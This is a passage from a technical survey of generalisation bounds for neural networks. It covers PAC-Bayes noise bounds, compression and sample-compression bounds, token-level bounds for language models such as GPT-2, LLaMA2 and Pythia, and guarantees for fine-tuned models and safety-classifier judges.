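The remaining question is how much noise meets this condition. Let the network have L layers of width h with spectral norms s₁ to s_L, and inputs of length at most B. If the noise added to layer i has spectral norm u_i, and u_i is at most s_i/L, the outputs change by at most

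e·B·(s₁⋯s_L)·(u₁/s₁ + … + u_L/s_L).

The noise can increase the spectral norm of each layer by a factor of at most 1 + 1/L. Over L layers these factors multiply to less than e, or 2.72, so the combined effect stays under control. For Gaussian noise, all the u_i are below σ√(2h·ln(4Lh)) with probability at least one half. Neyshabur and colleagues rescale the layers so that all have the same spectral norm β, which doesn't change a ReLU network's predictions. They can then choose

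σ = γ / (42·L·B·β^(L−1)·√(h·ln(4Lh))).

With the prior's centre at zero, the KL divergence is the sum of the squared Frobenius norms divided by 2σ². Substituting this σ gives a complexity term of order

√( B²·L²·h·ln(Lh)·(s₁⋯s_L)²·(‖W₁‖²/s₁² + … + ‖W_L‖²/s_L²) / (γ²n) ),

where ‖W_i‖ is the Frobenius norm of layer i. The product of spectral norms appears because it limits how far the noise can spread. The prior's σ depends on β, which the user learns only from the trained network, so the proof needs a grid of values for β. For five layers and 60,000 examples, about 15 values are enough.

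Dziugaite and Roy's numerical bounds are much tighter, as Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge. For a network with five layers of width 1,000, spectral norms of 1, Frobenius norms of 5, inputs of length 1 and a margin level of 1, the formula allows a σ of only about 0.00005. With 60,000 examples, the complexity term is then about 2,700. Dziugaite and Roy started their search with a prior standard deviation of 0.05, a thousand times larger, and the complexity term is inversely proportional to σ. The formula's σ has to be small enough to limit changes in the network's output even if every layer amplifies the noise as much as its spectral norm permits. In a numerical bound, the user instead measures the effect of the noise using the training data.

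Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, replace the uniform noise with noise that varies by direction. They describe the network by a *sensitivity matrix* A, chosen so that noise u changes no score by more than the length of Au. They look for the noise distribution that meets the margin condition with the smallest KL divergence from the prior, and solve a simplified version exactly. In a direction with sensitivity a, the posterior's variance is 1/(1 + ca²) times the prior's, where c grows with the size of the weights and shrinks with the margin. The noise therefore decreases as sensitivity increases, and keeps the prior's full variance in directions that don't affect the output.

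The result depends on A. If the output is equally sensitive to all directions within a layer, the factor h·ln(Lh) in the formula of Neyshabur and colleagues becomes h², which is worse for wide networks. If the output responds to only as many directions per layer as there are classes, K, the factor becomes K. For the five-layer network of width 1,000 with ten classes, the bound is about 11 times larger in the first case and 29 times smaller in the second, ignoring constants. Other choices of A suit convolutional networks and replace the norms of the full matrices with those of the filters.

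The improvement from h·ln(Lh) to K rests on a weaker argument than the original bound. Yi and colleagues approximate the change in the output by its linear part and drop the remainder, so the inequality is exact only for infinitely small noise. The sensitive directions also differ between inputs, but the margin condition requires a single noise distribution for all inputs. Even if the argument were rigorous, a 29-fold reduction from 2,700 would leave a complexity term of about 90, and the formula would still contain the product of the spectral norms.

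## How does compressing a network bound its error?

A compression bound depends on the size of the file needed to rebuild a trained network. If a short file can rebuild a network that classifies the training data well, the network's population risk is unlikely to be much higher than its training error, because there are few short files and so few networks that could have fitted the data by luck. The proof takes only a few lines, but making the file short enough is hard, since a useful bound on MNIST needs a file of a few hundred bytes.

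### From file length to error rate

A *prefix-free code* gives each network a string of bits in such a way that no string is the beginning of another. Imagine tossing a fair coin over and over, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The tosses begin with a particular string of L bits with probability 2^−L. They can't begin with two different strings from the code, because the shorter one would then be the beginning of the longer one. The probabilities of all the strings therefore add up to at most 1, so 2^−L can serve as a network's share of δ in the weighted union bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network that the code can describe satisfies

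generalisation gap ≤ √( (L·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

This is the *Occam bound*, named after Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Solving for L gives the longest file that keeps the gap below ε:

L ≤ (2nε² − ln(1/δ)) / ln 2.

With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a gap of 0.10 allows about 1,725 bits, or 216 bytes, which is two or three lines of plain text. Halving the gap cuts the number of bits allowed to about a quarter.

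| Gap | Longest file, 60,000 examples (MNIST) | Longest file, 1.28 million examples (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 53 bytes | 1.1 KiB |
| 0.10 | 216 bytes | 4.5 KiB |
| 0.20 | 865 bytes | 18 KiB |
| 0.50 | 5.3 KiB | 113 KiB |

### What counts towards the length

The *decoder*, the program that turns the file back into a network, doesn't count towards the compressed size if the user fixes it before seeing the training data. Anything that depends on that data has to go into the file, but the decoder can contain the rest, such as the architecture and the random initial weights.

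The bit count includes the file's length, since the end of a prefix-free string must be identifiable from the string itself. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* sets aside a fixed 72 bits for this. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) instead uses 2·log₂L bits for a file of L bits, which is about 23 when L is 3,000.

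If the user tries several settings and keeps the best, the bound must also count the bits needed to identify the chosen settings. Otherwise the choice of code would depend on the data. Picking one of H options, listed in advance, takes log₂H bits. Lotfi and colleagues' full search covers 720 combinations of settings, so it adds about 10 bits. For a 3,000-bit file and 60,000 examples, this raises the complexity term by only 0.0002.

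### Replacing a network that damps noise

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, looked for a property of trained networks that would explain why they have short descriptions. They added random noise to the input of one layer of VGG-19, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The noise vector had a tenth of the input's length, and the relative error it caused shrank rapidly through the later layers.

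A single matrix can have this effect. Suppose the matrix of a layer of width 1,000 has ten singular values of 10 and 990 of 0.1, and the signal lies along the directions that the matrix stretches by 10. Noise spreads evenly over all 1,000 directions, so the matrix shrinks most of it. If the noise is a tenth as long as the signal before the layer, it is about a hundredth as long afterwards. A matrix with 1,000 equal singular values would leave the ratio at a tenth.

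Arora and colleagues measure this with the *layer cushion*. They divide the length of the layer's output by the product of the matrix's Frobenius norm and the input's length, and take the smallest result over the training data. The cushion is 0.31 for the matrix with ten large singular values and 0.03 for the one with equal singular values. An *interlayer cushion* measures the same effect across several layers.

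If a network has large cushions, a crude approximation of its weights changes its output little. Before seeing the data, the user draws k random matrices with entries of +1 and −1. After training, the user multiplies a layer's weight matrix entry by entry with each random matrix and sums the products, which gives one number per random matrix. The decoder rebuilds the layer by multiplying each random matrix by its number and averaging the results. The rebuilt matrix equals the original on average, and its error behaves like random noise, which the later layers damp. The random matrices are part of the decoder, so the file contains only the k numbers, suitably rounded. The k needed for a layer is proportional to 1/(layer cushion × interlayer cushion)².

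The next table compares this count with the number of weights in some layers of VGG-19. It leaves out constants, logarithms and factors for the network's depth.

| Layer | Weights | Numbers needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,728 | 1,645 | 95% |
| 4 | 147,456 | 644,654 | 437% |
| 6 | 589,824 | 3,457,882 | 586% |
| 9 | 1,179,648 | 36,921 | 3.1% |
| 12 | 2,359,296 | 22,735 | 1.0% |
| 18 | 262,144 | 5,052 | 1.9% |

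The later layers, which hold most of the weights, compress to a few per cent of their size. Layers 4 and 6 don't compress at all, and their original weights alone number about 737,000, compared with 50,000 training images. The bound is therefore vacuous, though many orders of magnitude below the norm-based bounds that Arora and colleagues computed for the same network. Those bounds assume that each layer amplifies errors as much as its norm permits. A similar compression argument gives the norm-based bound of Neyshabur and colleagues if it uses this assumption instead of the measured cushions.

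The guarantee covers the rebuilt network, not the original. The proof shows that the two networks have similar scores on the training inputs, but Arora and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for new inputs.

### Pruning and rounding

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* compresses networks more directly, using standard engineering tools, and measures the size of the resulting file. *Pruning* sets most weights to zero, and *quantisation* rounds the rest to a few shared values. The file lists the shared values, the positions of the remaining weights and which shared value each weight takes.

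LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for MNIST, has 431,000 weights. Pruning kept 1.5% of them and quantisation reduced each to 4 bits, giving an 8.1 KiB file. Their values take up only about 3.2 KiB, and most of the file records their positions. Noise is then added to the weights, as in other PAC-Bayes bounds. The noisy network works about equally well with slightly different weights, so the file doesn't have to specify them as exactly. This saves 1.88 KiB, and the effective size of 6.23 KiB gives an error bound of 46%.

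For ImageNet, the paper used a version of MobileNet, a network designed to be small. Pruning removed 67% of its weights, and the effective size was 350 KiB. The resulting error bound of 96.5% was the first non-vacuous bound for this task. Random guessing among the thousand classes has an error of 99.9%, and the pruned network's error on held-out images was about 40%. The square-root formula would have given a bound of 123% for a training error of 35%. The paper instead used a PAC-Bayes bound by Olivier Catoni, which is tighter for large files and, like the kl inequality, never exceeds 100%.

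### Training in a random subspace

Lotfi and colleagues avoid storing positions by training far fewer numbers in the first place. They write the network's weights as

θ = θ₀ + P·w,

where θ₀ holds the initial weights and P is a random matrix that the user fixes in advance. Training adjusts only w, a list of d numbers, although the network may have hundreds of thousands of weights. Further training then rounds these numbers to a few levels and adjusts the levels at the same time. A final coding step gives common levels shorter codes than rare ones.

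For MNIST, the best bound used d = 1,000 and seven levels. Each number needs the most bits on average when the levels are equally common, at log₂7, or about 2.81, so the 1,000 numbers need at most 2,808 bits. The levels and their frequencies add 184 bits, so the file has at most 2,992 bits, or 374 bytes, before the small additions for its length and the search. The next table gives the results at 95% confidence.

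| Dataset | Initial weights | Compressed size | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random | 0.4 KiB | 11.6% |
| FashionMNIST (ten types of clothing) | Random | 0.8 KiB | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 1.2 KiB | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Trained on ImageNet | 1.0 KiB | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random | 4.1 KiB | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Trained on ImageNet | 2.8 KiB | 81.3% |
| ImageNet | Random | 46.3 KiB | 93.5% |

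Weights trained on ImageNet can go into the decoder because they don't depend on the CIFAR images. This lowers the bound considerably, since the file then encodes only what the network learned from the new task. When Lotfi and colleagues replaced the subspace with pruning but kept the other steps, the CIFAR-10 file grew from 1.2 to 57.8 KiB and the bound became vacuous.

Compressing the networks to files this small makes them much less accurate. Putting the reported sizes and bounds into the kl inequality gives a training error of roughly 30% for the compressed CIFAR-10 network with random initial weights, and roughly 70% for the ImageNet network. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, computed these bounds for training sets of different sizes and also found that the compressed network's training error was large. It rose towards the network's test error as the training set grew, while the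 KL divergence barely changed. They conclude that the bound arguably measures the quality of the compression scheme more than it explains how the original network generalises.

The KL divergence changes so little because d and the number of levels largely determine the file's length. With seven levels, d numbers never need more than about 2.81·d bits, plus a little for the levels themselves. A user who fixes d and the number of levels before training therefore knows an upper limit on the complexity term, but doesn't know how many training examples such a small network will get wrong. A cap on the weight norms has the same drawback.

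Lotfi and colleagues lowered their bounds to 1.4% on MNIST and 16.6% on CIFAR-10 by training the initial weights on part of the dataset, as with a learned PAC-Bayes prior. The best choice of d was then zero, so the bound again amounted to a test on held-out data.

### Back to the original network

Most users want a guarantee for the network they trained, not for a compressed replacement. Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2019), in *Compression Based Bound for Non-Compressed Network*, derive one by splitting the original network's generalisation gap into two parts:

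gap of original = gap of compressed + (gap of original − gap of compressed).

The compressed network belongs to a small class, so its gap is easy to bound. To bound the difference in brackets, the proof first shows that two networks with similar outputs on the training data also have similar outputs on new data. Their losses then differ only slightly on a typical example, so the average difference on the training set can't be far from the average difference on new data. The proof measures how far apart these averages can be using a *local* Rademacher complexity, which covers only pairs of networks whose outputs are close.

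The bound gains a term for the possible differences between the original and compressed networks, which depends on the large class that contains the original. To keep this term small, Suzuki and colleagues assume that the singular values of each weight matrix fall off quickly. The leading term then grows with the square root of the number of units instead of the number of weights. This is a large improvement, since a network with ten layers of width 1,000 has about 10,000 units and ten million weights. But the theorem contains a constant whose value nobody has specified, so the bound doesn't give a number for any particular network.

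*Bound to Disagree* uses extra data to compute a numerical bound on the original network's error. The original network can make a mistake only where the compressed network also makes one or where the two disagree. Its population risk is therefore at most the compressed network's risk plus the probability of disagreement. The user can estimate that probability from unlabelled examples not used in training. The compressed networks in the next table started from weights trained on 20% of the training set for MNIST and 50% for CIFAR-10.

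| Dataset | Compressed network: test error | Compressed network: bound | Original network: test error | Original network: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.89% | 2.45% | 0.50% | 3.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.95% | 20.15% | 5.84% | 35.06% |

On CIFAR-10, the original network is more accurate than the compressed one but has a worse guarantee. Their error rates differ by about nine percentage points, so they must disagree on at least about 9% of the test images, and the bound counts every disagreement as a mistake by the original.

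### Describing a network by its training examples

In *sample compression*, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1986, the description is a list of training examples. For example, a support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that depends only on a few examples, its support vectors, so training on these alone gives the same classifier.

The number of bits needed to specify which k of n examples were chosen is about the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible choices, or 4,166 bits for 500 out of 60,000. The images don't count towards this length, because the bound uses only the classifier's errors on the other n − k examples. For any given choice of k examples, the classifier doesn't depend on the others, so they can serve as test data. If a classifier determined by 500 examples makes no errors on the remaining 59,500, its population risk is at most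 4.8% with 99% confidence.

An ordinary neural network depends on all its training data. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2024), in *Sample Compression Unleashed*, describe an algorithm called Pick-To-Learn, by Dario Paccagnan and colleagues, that trains a network to depend on only some of it:

1. Start with an initial network and an empty list of examples.
2. Find the training example on which the network has the highest loss and add it to the list.
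3. Train the network on the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network classifies every example outside the list correctly.

Running the algorithm on the final list alone would produce the same network.

A sharper bound is specific to this algorithm. If the final network would misclassify a new example, then including that example in the training set would have made the algorithm pick at least one more. Since the new example comes from the same distribution as the others, the probability of such an error is roughly k/n, or 0.83% for 500 out of 60,000. The full theorem bounds the error at about 1.0% with 99% confidence. The bound depends only on k, n and δ, so a larger network gets the same guarantee if the algorithm picks the same number of examples. But the user learns k only when the algorithm stops, and each example it picks requires another round of training.

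When *Bound to Disagree* used Pick-To-Learn in place of the compressed file, the bounds for the original networks were 3.90% on MNIST and 57.13% on CIFAR-10.

### Why the architecture does not determine the size

How far a network compresses depends on the redundancy training left in its weights, and that depends on the data, as is clearest when the labels are random. A list of random labels for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes about 166,000 bits (50,000 × log₂10, or 20.3 KiB). A network that fits them all is a description of the list, because anyone with the images can run the network and read off the labels. Lotfi and colleagues explain that almost no random list has a description much shorter than the list itself. Fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than 11 bits.

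The Occam bound handles this case correctly. A classifier with population risk b gets all n training examples right with probability (1 − b)^n. Setting this equal to its share of δ, which is δ·2^−L, gives

b = 1 − exp( −(L·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

When L = n·log₂10, the bound is 90%, the error rate of random guessing. True labels have patterns, so a network can be used to describe them in fewer bits. In Lotfi and colleagues' experiments, the best network and the extra bits needed to correct its predictions described the true CIFAR-10 labels in a total of 8.6 KiB.

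How well a network compresses depends on the data, even when the labels are real. Lotfi and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one, each with about 500,000 weights. The convolutional network compressed better on CIFAR-10, but it lost this advantage when they shuffled the pixels of the images.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* pruned 56-layer networks of the same architecture, each trained on CIFAR-10 with a different proportion of random labels. Removing half the weights barely changed training accuracy, even for the network trained on entirely random labels. Removing more reduced training accuracy faster in the networks trained with more random labels.

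The number of weights is also a poor guide to the compressed size. When Lotfi and colleagues widened a convolutional network, its compressed size grew much more slowly than its number of weights. Even so, the best bound came from a network with only slightly more weights than there were training images.

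## Do compression bounds work for large language models?

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss on a token is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens has a loss of log₂V bits per token. For GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this is about 15.6 bits, and a bound on GPT-2's loss is non-vacuous if it is below that.

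The Occam bound does not apply directly to this loss, because it requires a loss with a fixed range and independent examples. The negative logarithm has no upper limit, so a single token with a predicted probability of zero makes the average loss infinite. The tokens in a text are also not independent, since each depends on the ones before it. Researchers have worked around both problems and now have non-vacuous bounds for models with billions of weights, but these bounds guarantee less than one might expect.

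### Limiting the loss

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, mix a little random guessing into every prediction:

smoothed probability = (1 − α) × model's probability + α/V.

With this *prediction smoothing*, every token has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss can't exceed log₂(V/α). Smoothing raises the loss on any token only slightly, because the smoothed probability is at least 1 − α times the original. For GPT-2 with α = 0.1, the loss stays within a range of 18.8 bits and rises by at most 0.15 bits on any token. With α = 0.01, the range is 22.2 bits and the rise is at most 0.015 bits. The complexity term is proportional to the range, so the user searches for the α that gives the lowest bound. They can do this after training because α counts as part of the model's description.

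### From documents to tokens

The same paper deals with dependence by treating each document as one example, because documents can be independent even if the tokens inside them are not. But a document often contains thousands of tokens, so n becomes far smaller and the model has to fit into a far smaller file. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models through low-rank updates confined to a random subspace, much as they had done for image classifiers. The version with 124 million weights had a bound of 12.12 bits per token, the first non-vacuous value for a language model of this kind. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences. The same architecture, trained in the ordinary way, had a held-out loss of 4.35 bits and a vacuous bound of 70.76.

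*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts individual tokens instead. At each position in the training text, it compares the model's actual loss with its expected loss if the source of the text supplied a new next token and everything before it stayed the same. The difference is zero on average, whatever the earlier text was. The differences aren't independent, since each can depend on earlier tokens, but their average still tends towards zero. Azuma's inequality gives an exponential limit on the probability that this average is large, as Hoeffding's inequality does for independent examples. The weighted union bound then works as before, with n now the number of tokens.

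With billions of examples, the file can be much larger, and rounding the weights of an ordinary trained model is enough compression.

| Model | Training tokens in the bound | Bound (bits per token) | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 9 billion | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 9 billion | 8.50 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 9 billion | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 1.2 trillion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
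| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 1.2 trillion | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 1.2 trillion | 6.39 | 14.97 |

These were the first non-vacuous bounds for models that people use. But within each model family, the bound gets worse as the models get larger, even though larger models predict text better. The largest LLaMA2 model takes up about ten times as many bits as the smallest, so its complexity term is about three times as large, which outweighs its lower training loss.

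### What a token-level bound guarantees

A token-level bound limits the average loss over the contexts in the training text, with only the next token redrawn, so it doesn't cover new contexts. This is a weak test where the context largely determines the next token. After "the capital of France is", a new draw will nearly always give the same token, so a model that had memorised the text would do just as well. At the start of a sentence, many continuations are possible, and memorising one of them helps little. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues used LLaMA2-7B as a stand-in for the true source of text and found that many positions allow a range of next tokens, so pure memorisation can't produce a low bound.

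They also estimated the bounded quantity itself for four sizes of GPT-2, again using LLaMA2-7B to supply the new tokens, and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other language tasks. This supports the choice of quantity but not the use of the bounds to rank models, because the GPT-2 bounds in the table above rise with model size, as does accuracy on those tasks.

The choice of loss also limits what these bounds guarantee. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to what people wrote, including their mistakes, so a bound on it doesn't limit how often the model makes false statements, gives harmful advice or fails at a task. When a model writes a long answer, it soon produces contexts that appear nowhere in the training text, and the guarantee doesn't extend to them. The chat versions of LLaMA2, which Meta trained further for dialogue, have worse bounds than the base models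 because that training made them worse at predicting ordinary text.

### Bounds at 20 tokens per weight

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) examines how these bounds change when model and dataset grow together. For a fixed amount of computation, developers get the lowest loss by training on roughly 20 tokens per weight, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Under this rule, a larger model has more weights to describe but also proportionally more data.

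They first replaced Azuma's inequality, which allows for every token's loss to vary across the whole range. In practice, most losses vary much less. Their new inequality, a relative of the kl inequality, measures this variation on the training data by comparing each token's loss with the loss expected under the model's own probabilities.

The result uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits. Let N be the number of weights, b the number of bits per weight after quantisation and D the number of training tokens. The central quantity is the code length per training token,

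C = (N/D)·b·ln 2,

plus a confidence term that is negligible for billions of tokens. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss of the smoothed, quantised model ≤ training loss of the original + C·ln V + Σ·√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap.

The left-hand side is the token-level average over training contexts, and Σ measures the variation in the loss. In the paper's example, a vocabulary of 50,000, 3 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight give C = 0.104.

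| Term | What it covers | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| C·ln V | The length of the model's description | 1.12 |
| Σ·√C, with Σ = 0.1 | Variation in the loss between tokens | 0.03 |
| √(2C) | Prediction smoothing | 0.46 |
| Quantisation gap | The rise in training loss from rounding the weights | 0.10 |
| Total | | 1.71 |

Finzi and colleagues round C up to 1/9 and get about 1.8 nats. Adding this to the training loss of such a model, which is around 2 nats, gives a bound on its total loss of about 3.8 nats, compared with about 11 for random guessing. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of 14%. The bound guarantees about 2%, and random guessing would give 0.002%. Much of the bound's tightness comes from the new inequality. With the same smoothing, Azuma's inequality would give about 3.0 nats instead of about 1.4.

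The guarantee covers the smoothed model, and the smoothing is not small. The proof sets α to about C/(1 + C), which is 9% in the example. In text generated from the smoothed model, about one token in eleven would be a random draw from the whole vocabulary. The next table shows how the two main terms and the smoothing depend on the number of bits per weight, still at 20 tokens per weight.

| Bits per weight | C·ln V | √(2C) | Sum (nats) | Random guessing mixed in |
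|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.53 | 2.03 | 12% |
| 3 | 1.12 | 0.46 | 1.58 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 1.12 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.3% |

Finzi and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights. Its developers published the training data and many intermediate versions of each model, so Finzi and colleagues could pick the version of each that was trained on about 20 tokens per weight. No saved version of the two smallest models matched well, so the paper interpolates between neighbouring ones. Finzi and colleagues rounded all weights to 4 bits with GPTQ, a standard quantisation method. Rounding didn't work properly on the largest model, with 12 billion weights, so the paper leaves it out.

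For the remaining models, the bound fell as size increased. At a fixed 4 bits per weight, only the small terms in the generalisation gap shrink with scale, although the paper's title suggests that the gap as a whole shrinks steadily. Σ fell towards about 0.27, somewhat above the value in the worked example, and the quantisation gap fell too, but together they contribute only a fraction of a nat. The two main terms stay at about 2.0 nats for every model, as the first row of the table shows. Most of the improvement in the bound must therefore come from the lower training loss of larger models. For the gap to shrink substantially, larger models would need fewer bits per weight.

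### How much information do the weights hold?

There are reasons to think compression bounds work for large language models. A model with a billion weights trained on only one sentence has learned very little, but a quantised file of its weights still has to list a billion numbers. *Prequential coding*, which Jorma Rissanen and Philip Dawid introduced in 1984, describes a model through its training data instead. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the model's predictions, so that likely tokens take few bits. The receiver decodes it, and both sides then train on that batch. They repeat this for each batch until the receiver has the complete text and a trained model identical to the sender's.

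The file's total length is the sum of the losses during training, or the area under the training curve, and it doesn't depend on the number of weights. But the file includes the whole text, so with 20 tokens per weight and a loss of 2 nats per token, it takes about 58 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits of an uncompressed weight.

Finzi and colleagues therefore subtract the bits that the trained model would need to encode the same text. The remainder, which is the area between the training curve and the final loss, is an estimate of how much the model has learned. On the Pythia models it grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights, whereas the size of a quantised file grows in direct proportion. At the sizes they tested, the estimate was still larger than the 4-bit file and gave worse bounds. The paper's text predicts that the estimate will become smaller than the file at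 about 20 billion weights, but a figure caption gives about 30 billion. Setting the fitted curve equal to 4 bits per weight gives 22 billion. Neither of the paper's figures is precise, because the fitted exponent is uncertain by ±0.1 and every model in the fit has fewer than 22 billion weights.

A bound that uses this estimate is also not a rigorous guarantee, because the union bound requires an actual code. The subtraction gives only a number, not a file of that length from which anyone could rebuild the model.

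### Requential coding

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, closed this gap in July 2026. Their method produces a valid code and avoids paying for the unpredictable part of the text. It uses two models, a *student*, which the file describes, and a *teacher*, which usually trains on real text and never enters the file. The encoder and decoder agree beforehand on the student's initial weights, its training procedure and the seed of a random number generator. The encoder then repeats four steps:

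1. Use the seed and the student's current predictions to generate a numbered list of candidate batches of text.
2. Use the teacher to select one candidate, by a rule that makes the selected batch a random sample from the teacher's distribution.
3. Write the number of that candidate to the file.
4. Train the student on the selected batch.

The decoder does not have the teacher. It reads each number, regenerates the corresponding batch from the seed and the student, and trains its copy of the student in the same way, so both sides end with the same student.

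Each step takes about as many bits as the KL divergence of the teacher's distribution from the student's. When the two distributions match, the encoder can use the first candidate, whose number takes almost no space. When they differ, it has to go further down the list to find text typical of the teacher, and larger numbers take more bits. Suppose the teacher gives a coin a 90% probability of landing heads and the student gives it 80%. Prequential coding would need 0.52 bits per toss, mostly to record the outcome. Requential coding needs only 0.05 bits, because it encodes just the difference between the two distributions.

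The student learns only if the teacher is ahead of it, but any disagreement between them lengthens the file. Qiu and colleagues keep the two close by averaging the teacher's weights over recent steps. They also occasionally reset the teacher to a copy of the student and train it on real text until it regains its earlier loss. The student's training pauses while this happens, so the file doesn't grow.

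Producing the file for a large model is infeasible in practice, because the length of the candidate list grows exponentially with the KL divergence. But computing a bound requires only the file's length, which one can find by drawing each batch directly from the teacher, training the student on it and adding up the divergences. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) had already used this sum to measure how much a model can learn from a dataset. The actual length varies randomly around its expected value, but the estimated variation was below 1% for a model with 100 million weights.

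### Shorter codes for larger models

On web text, the requential code used about 1 bit per weight for models trained on 20 tokens per weight. Qiu and colleagues put the code lengths into the 2025 theorem and compared the resulting bounds with those for idealised 4-bit quantisation, assuming that rounding does no damage. The requential bound was lower for models trained at this ratio with up to a billion weights. The earlier table gives an idea of the difference, since going from 4 bits to 1 reduces the two main terms from 2.03 to 0.64 nats. Even perfect 2-bit quantisation would leave them at 1.12 nats.

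The number of bits per weight also fell as models grew, following a power law on both web text and images once the smallest models were left out. If this continued indefinitely, C would approach zero and so would the gap. The fit rests on five models per dataset, so extending the trend that far, or to any model not yet trained, is an extrapolation. As C shrinks, smoothing becomes the larger of the two main terms, as in the last row of the table. Finzi and colleagues suspect that this part of the proof is needlessly pessimistic.

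On a third dataset, in which each character of text is a token, the gap was only 0.26 nats for a model with 247 million weights. This isn't directly comparable with the figures above. The vocabulary has only 96 characters, so random guessing has a loss of 4.6 nats, and a word takes several predictions instead of one or two.

With the training data fixed at 2 billion tokens, the requential bound and the test loss both improved as models grew. Quantisation bounds get worse, because the compressed file grows while the amount of data doesn't. At a given loss, larger models had shorter requential codes in absolute terms, because they learn more from each batch and so need fewer selections to reach that loss.

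Qiu and colleagues also trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Its training loss kept falling, but the complexity terms soon rose faster than the loss fell, so the bound was lowest after about one pass through the data. They interpret this as a prediction of gradual overfitting. The size of a quantised file would not show this rise, because it is the same after one pass as after ten. However, some of the rise comes from the method itself, because the code records every selection and never gets shorter, even if the student later forgets what it learned. Further passes over a fixed dataset can therefore only increase the complexity terms, and the informative part is how fast they rise compared with the fall in training loss.

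The guarantee covers only the student, which has trained only on text that it generated itself. It does not cover the teacher, which is the model a developer would ordinarily train and release. A developer can distil an existing model into a student and bound the student, but the student will be an imperfect copy. Calculating the bound requires running the teacher and student together, which takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training and twice the memory. If saved versions of the teacher already exist, the extra computation falls to about a third of a training run.

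### Bounds for fine-tuned models and judges

Many developers adapt a published model to a task with a small amount of further training. If the published model didn't learn from the task's examples, it can go into the decoder, like the weights trained on ImageNet, so the file describes only the changes made by the further training. The bound can then apply to success at the task instead of next-token loss.

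*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) proves bounds for models that learn by trial and error on problems with automatically checkable answers. The examples are whole problems, which can be independent, so the dependence between tokens no longer matters. But the model picks its tokens at random, so it may solve a problem once and fail the next time. The proof separates this randomness from the weights. The user draws random numbers in advance, adds a separate random number to each possible token's score and takes the token with the highest total. With the right distribution of random numbers, this is equivalent to ordinary sampling, and the answer becomes a fixed function of the problem, the random numbers and the weights.

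To keep the file short, they first train a teacher without size limits, then distil it into a student that differs from the base model by very few numbers, as few as one. The students kept 84–97% of the teachers' performance. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy and 9–51% above the base model's.

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) applied the same idea to *judges*, models that monitor other models' output by classifying each pair of prompt and response as safe or unsafe. They adapted five published safety models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, to four labelled datasets.

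Their most compact method trains as few as one number per layer. For a judge with 32 layers, 2 bits per number and a 16-bit scale shared by all layers, the total is 80 bits. With 792 examples, the Occam bound then has a complexity term of 0.19 at 95% confidence, so even a very small dataset can support a useful guarantee. The ranges in the table cover the five judges. The bounds hold at 95% confidence and use a form equivalent to the kl inequality. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, trains many more numbers.

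| Dataset | Labelled examples | Compact method: test error | Compact method: bound | LoRA: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Content Moderation | 1,344 | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% | 14.0–14.6% |

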